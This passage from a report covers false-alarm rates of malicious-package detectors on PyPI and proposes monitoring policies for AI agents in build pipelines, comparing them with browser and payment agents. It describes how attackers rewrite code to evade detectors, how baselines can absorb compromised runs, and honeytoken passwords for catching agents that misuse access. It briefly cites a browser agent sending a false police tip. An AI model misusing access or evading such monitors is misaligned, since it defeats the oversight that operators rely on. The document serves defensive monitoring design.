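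Later scanners have done much better. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning detector on about 92,000 releases uploaded to PyPI over 37 days. Of these, 216 were known to be malicious, or about 1 in 425. The table shows the detector's results at five thresholds.

| Intended limit on false alarms | False alarms a day | Malicious releases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
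|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 743 | 208 of 216 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 247 | 196 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 21 | 180 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 92 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 77 | 69% |

When the false-alarm limit is tightened from 1% to 0.1%, the share of malicious releases the detector catches falls from 83% to 43%. Montaruli and colleagues argue that the 0.1% setting suits PyPI's administrators, because reading its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But the administrators would also have to read the true alarms, bringing the total to about 33 minutes a week, more than the 20 they had available. Even the strictest setting produced nearly 40 times as many false alarms as their 0.001% limit allows.

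*MalGuard* (2025), another learned detector, flagged 144 of 64,348 packages collected from PyPI in about five weeks. Reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstration packages that used suspicious functions harmlessly, and six were pranks. The false-alarm rate was about 0.05%. The detection rate is unknown because reviewers examined only the flagged packages.

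### Moving a package threshold to one company

Montaruli and colleagues also tested their detector on the packages that one multinational software company used. They took the threshold that gave 10% false alarms across PyPI and applied it to 1,596 releases. The detector raised 46 false alarms, just over one a day, and the rate of 2.9% was well within the 10% limit. None of the company's packages came under attack during the test, so it couldn't measure whether the borrowed threshold would still catch 91% of malicious releases, as it did on PyPI.

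The result could easily have been the opposite with a different scanner. In Vu and colleagues' tests, PyPI's own rules flagged 68% of randomly chosen packages but 94% of popular ones when applied to every Python file. Popular packages contained much more code, which gave them more chances to match a rule. A company that relies mostly on popular packages might therefore get more false alarms than PyPI as a whole with a rule-based scanner, but fewer with a learned one. An operator needs to test its scanner on its own harmless packages.

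Results on old data also overstated live detection. With false alarms limited to 1%, an earlier version of the detector by Montaruli and colleagues caught about 95% of malicious packages on a standard benchmark but only 69% in a live test. Adding 80 days of live PyPI releases to its training data raised detection in a later live test from 71% to 83%. This supports using a benchmark to build a first detector and live activity to improve it.

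### A first policy for a build agent

Products such as StepSecurity's learn a build job's normal network connections over a fixed number of runs. Package registries combine automatic scans with reports from outsiders. The policy proposed below for an agent inside the pipeline goes beyond these practices.

A person should approve every release and every change to a live system from the first day. A company that publishes five releases a week can easily do this, although PyPI's administrators could not check 20,000. The reviewer can use a package scanner with a loose threshold. At the setting that gave a 30% false-alarm rate on PyPI, the detector caught 96% of malicious releases, and five releases a week would produce 1.5 false alarms. A clean scan should not replace the review, because attackers can rewrite their code to avoid detection. Montaruli and colleagues used such rewriting to reduce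 their best standard detector's success rate from 95% to 24%, although training it on rewritten packages recovered most of the loss.

Jobs that respond to strangers, such as sorting incoming bug reports, should have no access to the passwords needed for publishing. The company can also place fake passwords where no legitimate job should use them and raise an alarm whenever someone tries one. This alarm needs no baseline and should almost never be false, though it won't catch an agent that misuses access it was legitimately given.

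For everything else, the company can record scores for about 300 runs, have staff read the highest-scoring ones, and then let alarms pause jobs automatically. It can start doing this sooner than the operator of a browser or payment agent can, because staff can restart a wrongly paused build. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with a person available to clear the alarm quickly.

The weakest assumption is that the first runs were harmless. A job that installs a malicious package will install it on every run. If one of 12 equally common jobs is compromised, it makes up 8% of the baseline, so a threshold set to flag 1% of runs will treat most of its thefts as normal. A company that began installing the Amazon password stealer in 2021 could have collected more than three years of consistent logs with the theft in every run. Before computing a threshold, staff should examine at least one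 complete run of each job, including every network address it contacts.

The table compares the three domains. The published practice row describes what companies and banks already do, and the next row contains only proposals.

| | Browser agents | Financial agents | Build-pipeline agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One user request | One customer instruction and all its payments | One run of a job, with releases counted separately |
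| Variety of harmless behaviour | Very wide, with new sites every day | Narrower, but many agents may act at once | Narrow, because jobs repeat |
| Actions that are hard to undo | Submitted forms, sent messages, purchases | Payments to new recipients | Published releases, exposed passwords |
| Records that can help before launch | Requests from human users, for the agent to carry out in a test environment | Known recipients and usual amounts, but not the timing of people's payments | Logs of the same jobs, though scripts produced most of them |
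| Time until an error is known | 72 days for the false police tip, and possibly never | Weeks to more than a year | Minutes for a failed build, up to years for a malicious package |
| Published practice | Anthropic blocks flagged actions in internal tests and has turned off live internet access there | Banks review samples just above and below a threshold | StepSecurity learns from a set number of runs, and PyPI has relied on outside researchers |
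| Proposed first policy | Customer approves anything sent to an outsider; scores only select tasks for review | Known recipients and a daily limit; reviewers read high-scoring payments before the money leaves | A person approves every release; alarms can pause other jobs after about 300 runs |
| Weakest premise | Future tasks will resemble the first ones | Fraudulent payments score higher than honest ones | The first runs were harmless |
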